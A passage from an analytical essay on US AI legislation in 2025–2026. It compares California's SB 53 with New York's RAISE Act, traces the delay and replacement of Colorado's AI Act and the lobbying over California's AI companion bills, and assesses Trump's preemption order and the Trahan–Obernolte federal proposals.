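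Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 mainly because it singled out models by size and cost. SB 53 still singles out models by size, and also by the developer's revenue. Its opening section states that smaller companies' models may become dangerous and need another law. So SB 53 didn't really address his main objection, and he seems more likely to have signed it because its duties were lighter.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts that New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE or replace all of it with California's law. She and Bores compromised, and she signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it.

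Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (2026) that Hochul gave no public explanation. But in a memorandum she issued with the bill, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027.

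The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, copies California's definitions and most of its publishing rules, often word for word. The ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk is gone. These are the main differences that remain:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
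| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement naming their main owners and renew it every two years |
| New whistleblower protections | Yes | None |

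The moratorium would have stopped both states from enforcing these laws, because they impose new duties on AI developers and carry civil rather than criminal penalties. Bores and Gounardes had RAISE in mind when they condemned the plan. *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible* (Gounardes, 2025) contains their joint warning of "a 10-year regulatory vacuum".

Phillips-Robins and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, see the similarity of the two laws as evidence against fears of a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier AI. A developer that complies with SB 53 has already done most of what New York's law requires. Both laws also let the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. SB 53 prevents a patchwork within California by overriding new city and county rules on how frontier developers manage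 catastrophic risk.

This gives some support to Tsukayama's view that states can learn from one another, but it involves only two states, and New York's governor had to threaten a veto to get this result. The states also converged on the weaker version. Phillips-Robins and Singer report that many people saw the changes to RAISE as a concession to the technology industry. Tsukayama had told Lima-Strong that she would be watching for that sort of influence.

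## Colorado, California and the return of preemption, August 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, Tsukayama said that legislators elsewhere were watching Colorado, whose algorithmic discrimination law was due to take effect the following February. Colorado delayed the law in August and replaced it in May 2026. Over the same months, preemption came back, first in talks on a defense bill, then in an executive order, and finally in the House draft that Representative Trahan defended on the podcast.

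### The Colorado AI Act and its replacement

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as whether they got a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. It gave separate duties to developers, which make these systems, and deployers, which use them. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

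A developer of software that scores rental applications, for example, would have had to tell landlords the software's purpose, what kind of data went into it, how the company had tested it for bias and its known limits. If the company learned that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

Deployers had more duties. They had to run a program to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people beforehand that AI would play a part in a decision. Anyone turned down could ask for the reasons, correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if feasible. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip some of these steps. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

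On August 29, 2025, Lima-Strong interviewed Jesse Paul and Taylor Dolven of the Colorado Sun, who had followed the lobbying at a special legislative session. The show notes, in Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025), describe "frenzied negotiations" over whether to expand or dilute the act. According to the notes, legislators agreed only to delay its start from February to June 2026. The notes slightly misdescribe the act by saying that developers, rather than deployers, must assess impacts.

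Governor Jared Polis had put the AI law on the agenda of a session meant to deal with a budget shortfall. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reported four bills and more than 150 lobbyists. Oduro's *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025), an opinion article for Tech Policy Press, described the main contest as one between two of the bills. Business groups supported HB 1008, which would have delayed and weakened the act. Consumer advocates supported SB 4, which would have kept protections against discrimination but reduced the duties of businesses and state agencies.

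Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, the act's main champion, also championed SB 4. He told his colleagues that no compromise could satisfy everyone, and SB 4 ended up only delaying the act. Oduro reports that companies objected especially to making developers responsible for the effects of their systems. In StateScoop's *The cost of delaying Colorado's AI Act*, Representative Brianna Titone named Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce as sources of the pressure.

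The developers' complaint was reasonable, since they can't watch how every customer uses a product. But a landlord can't inspect the data behind a tenant score either, so a law that binds only deployers would leave nobody responsible for a flaw in the software. Business groups and Polis also argued more broadly that the act might stifle innovation. Polis had supported Congress's proposed moratorium, which would have stopped his own state from enforcing the act.

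Business Law Today denied that the session was a victory for the technology companies, because the act was "still standing". Less than nine months later, on May 14, 2026, Polis replaced the act by signing SB 189, which relies mainly on notices to the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that SB 189 removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As Oduro had warned, the delay gave the industry another session to weaken the act.

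### Lobbying over AI companions in California

The podcast's next episode on a fight over state AI legislation, released on September 26, 2025, was about children and AI companions, chatbots that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. California's legislature had passed two bills on these chatbots. AB 1064, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have banned companies from offering them to minors unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, required companies to tell users who might be misled that they were talking to an AI, keep a protocol for conversations about suicide, and take reasonable measures to stop companions from steering minors toward sexual conduct.

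In *California Becomes Frontline in Battle Over AI Companions*, Hendrix interviewed Lima-Strong about his reporting (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). They presented the story as a lobbying fight, with advocates largely behind AB 1064 and several industry groups behind SB 243. They disclosed that a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism had supported the reporting.

The figures come from the article behind the episode. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, went through state filings for the first half of the year and Meta's library of political ads:

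| Group | Lobbying in California, January to June 2025 | Recent ads on Facebook and Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 | No figure given |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 | About $10,000, against AB 1064 |
| CCIA | $60,000 | No figure given |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | More than $50,000, on several California issues |
| Common Sense Media | More than $94,000 | No figure given |
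| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | No figure given |

The first four, all industry groups, together spent about five times as much on lobbying as the two advocacy groups. But the totals cover every bill each group worked on, so the amount spent lobbying on companions is unknown. The filings for the busiest months, July to September, were not yet public.

According to the article, several industry groups opposed SB 243 until its author dropped outside audits and exempted products such as video games. Common Sense Media and the state's pediatricians then withdrew their support. Two people briefed on the talks told Lima-Strong that Governor Newsom's office had been consulted on the amendments. The episode resembles the tactic Tsukayama had warned about in July, in which companies back a weak bill to head off a stronger one.

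Newsom signed SB 243 in October but vetoed AB 1064, arguing that its broad restrictions might keep minors off these products altogether. Industry groups had made much the same objection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that SB 243 lets injured people sue, so the law still has some force. The American Innovators Network had asked him to veto both bills, partly because it feared such lawsuits.

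Lima-Strong returned to children's safety on January 11, 2026. The guests were Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank that advocates age verification; Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which has criticized laws that require it; and Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media. In the show notes, Tech Policy Press mentioned a "flurry" of proposals in Congress that could set a national standard on the issue.

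### The defense bill and Trump's executive order

Republicans tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, through the annual defense policy bill. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-leaning Democrats, voted by a supermajority to oppose the attempt. The caucus counted around 100 AI measures that 38 states had adopted that year, far more than the couple of dozen Brennen had mentioned in July. In a letter on November 26, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) urged the leaders of both chambers to keep a moratorium out of the bill. The attempt failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

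The order gave federal agencies several ways to put pressure on states:

- The attorney general had to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. States with such laws would lose access to broadband money left over after building networks, from the same program that Senator Cruz had tried to use in the moratorium fight.
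- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had to issue a statement on state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. If a state made a company alter an accurate result to avoid discrimination, the argument goes, the state would be requiring deception, which federal law forbids.

Trump defended the order by pointing to China, which he said is unified because President Xi has the only vote. His AI adviser, David Sacks, promised to fight only "the most onerous examples of state regulations" and to leave children's safety laws alone, as WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported. Federal Communications Commission chair Brendan Carr said state-by-state rules may discourage startups and smaller firms. These are arguments for a national law, which only Congress can pass.

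The podcast covered the order three days after Trump signed it. In *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, Hendrix (2025) introduced Olivier Sylvain by saying he had written an article predicting that the order would fail. The episode had no second guest to defend the order. Tech Policy Press posted the interview without a transcript, but Sylvain's article explains his reasoning.

Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, relied on *Gonzales v. Oregon*. In that case, the Justice Department had tried to stop Oregon doctors from prescribing lethal drugs to dying patients by declaring that this was not a legitimate medical purpose under federal drug law. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that Congress had not clearly authorized the department to make that declaration. Congress has passed even less on state AI laws, so Sylvain expected the executive order to fail in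 court too.

Sylvain took the commerce argument more seriously. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits, and in the 1990s one struck down a New York law against online pornography on such grounds. He replied that companies can now detect where users are and adapt a service to each state. That works well for a pricing tool or a companion app but less well for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since a developer doesn't train a separate model for each state.

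He thought the FTC statement was the most credible part of the order, but still a poor fit for the agency's power over deception, which is meant for scams and false advertising. He argued that most AI outputs can't be proved true or false the way a sales claim can. That argument seems too broad, because a chatbot's answer about a date or a drug dose can be plainly wrong. It is more persuasive for a score that ranks job applicants, the kind of output Colorado's law was about.

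The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, added that the Justice Department could not sue under the order alone and would have to rely on a federal statute or a constitutional provision. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn told its clients to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order*. The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was about a month overdue when the Regulatory Oversight Podcast's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026) discussed it. On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. Polis had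 signed a replacement for Colorado's law by then. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement isn't binding, so a judge could ignore it.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over the Colorado AI Act, but the state rewrote it before any court ruled. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a ruling before Congress wrote a statute. So Sylvain's prediction that the order would be dead on arrival in court remains largely untested.

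The order may have influenced states even without a ruling. A speaker on the Regulatory Oversight Podcast suggested that its effect had "already been baked in", because legislators had stopped pursuing the bills it targeted and passed more bills on chatbots. But five months before the order, Brennen had described algorithmic discrimination bills as struggling, and Colorado's governor had wanted changes from the start. The order also didn't deter every legislature, since Illinois passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

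### Trahan and the Great American AI Act

Hendrix interviewed Trahan on June 10, 2026, six days after she and Obernolte published their 269-page draft. Trahan said that Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April that is exceptionally good at hacking, had shown "in an instant" how large the risks were.

The draft's strictest rules would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model before releasing it, and tell the government about serious incidents. Private auditors, licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would check their work. The penalty could reach $1 million per violation. Trahan said CAISI's budget would increase "tenfold", from $15 million to $100 million a year, though that is less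 than a sevenfold increase.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Hendrix asked Trahan why she had come to support preemption, given how many Democrats disliked it. She replied that the talks hadn't started with preemption, and that one standard makes sense for the models themselves, where catastrophic risks originate. She said the expiry date would force Congress to review its work. Congress never had to do that with Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what users post.

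Unions had come out strongly against the draft, and Hendrix asked Trahan what she would say to them. She answered that "labor is not a monolith" and described rules that would make employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in mass layoffs. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

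Hendrix also raised the lack of a federal privacy law. Trahan agreed that it was unacceptable and said the draft would preserve state privacy laws and rely on them.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives reason to doubt that assurance. The draft would protect generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after a model's release. But Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, not how the legislature labels it. He cites a case about California's ban on selling meat from certain mistreated pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate.

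A state might forbid companion apps from having sexual conversations with minors and apply the rule only to the companies that run the apps. By the same reasoning, a court might treat the rule as one on development and block it if those companies could comply only by retraining the model. Hendrix had asked Trahan about almost exactly this situation. Trahan said she wanted to fix any genuine ambiguity, but her answer described her intention more than the text.

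Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override some California privacy rules on automated decisions, a California law on disclosing training data, and even SB 189, Colorado's milder replacement. Trahan's office confirmed to the Washington Examiner that the draft would override the training data law. That law isn't about catastrophic risk, so the draft reached beyond SB 53 and other catastrophic-risk laws.

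Bullock still called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. Federal agencies could write detailed rules for auditors, which a state like Illinois has little capacity to do. Without such rules, auditors whom AI companies choose and pay would compete to be the least demanding. But he found that the draft didn't make clear what would happen if an auditor judged a company's precautions inadequate, and that it protected whistleblowers only when they reported violations of federal law, a protection state laws already provide.

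He concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, mainly because it would block state laws that nobody had thought of yet. His conclusion depends on a guess about what states would pass by 2029, but they had passed three frontier AI laws in less than a year, while Congress had passed none.

Others could object that the draft preempted too little. It was meant to leave most rules on products alone, and chatbot bills were the most common kind of AI bill that states passed in spring 2026. A company selling a hiring tool nationwide would still have faced different rules in different states. Some people want a single national rulebook to reduce costs, but the draft would have provided one mainly for the few companies that can best afford to follow 50 sets of state rules.

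### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Opposition came quickly from both parties. Republican Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", and the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive dialogue. On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states, nearly half of them Republicans, asked Congress to reject the three-year freeze, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026).

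Trahan had told Hendrix that the draft was "an opening bid, not a final answer", and she did change it. On July 23 she and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill developed from the draft's rules on frontier models. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows how far it moved:

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Revenue of at least $500 million a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years, with extra duties for the very largest |
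| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |

The new bill would also let the Commerce Department suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time. Two days after the June interview, the department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Fable 5 model. Bullock saw that improvised decision as proof that the government needed clear legal powers.

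The narrower preemption is close to the trade Bullock had called reasonable, in which federal rules replace state rules on the same subject. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, who had worried about the June draft, called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date.

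The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it has not become law. It will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will control the House in the next Congress. In June, Axios expected a Democratic majority to prefer its own framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal (*Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026), but in late November Broadband Breakfast still described hers as the leading bill.

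Trahan has moved further toward the states. On November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. That would answer the complaint by Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project that the June draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". But it would give up much of the uniformity that Obernolte wanted, and somebody would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. The technology trade group CCIA is still asking for a single national rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).
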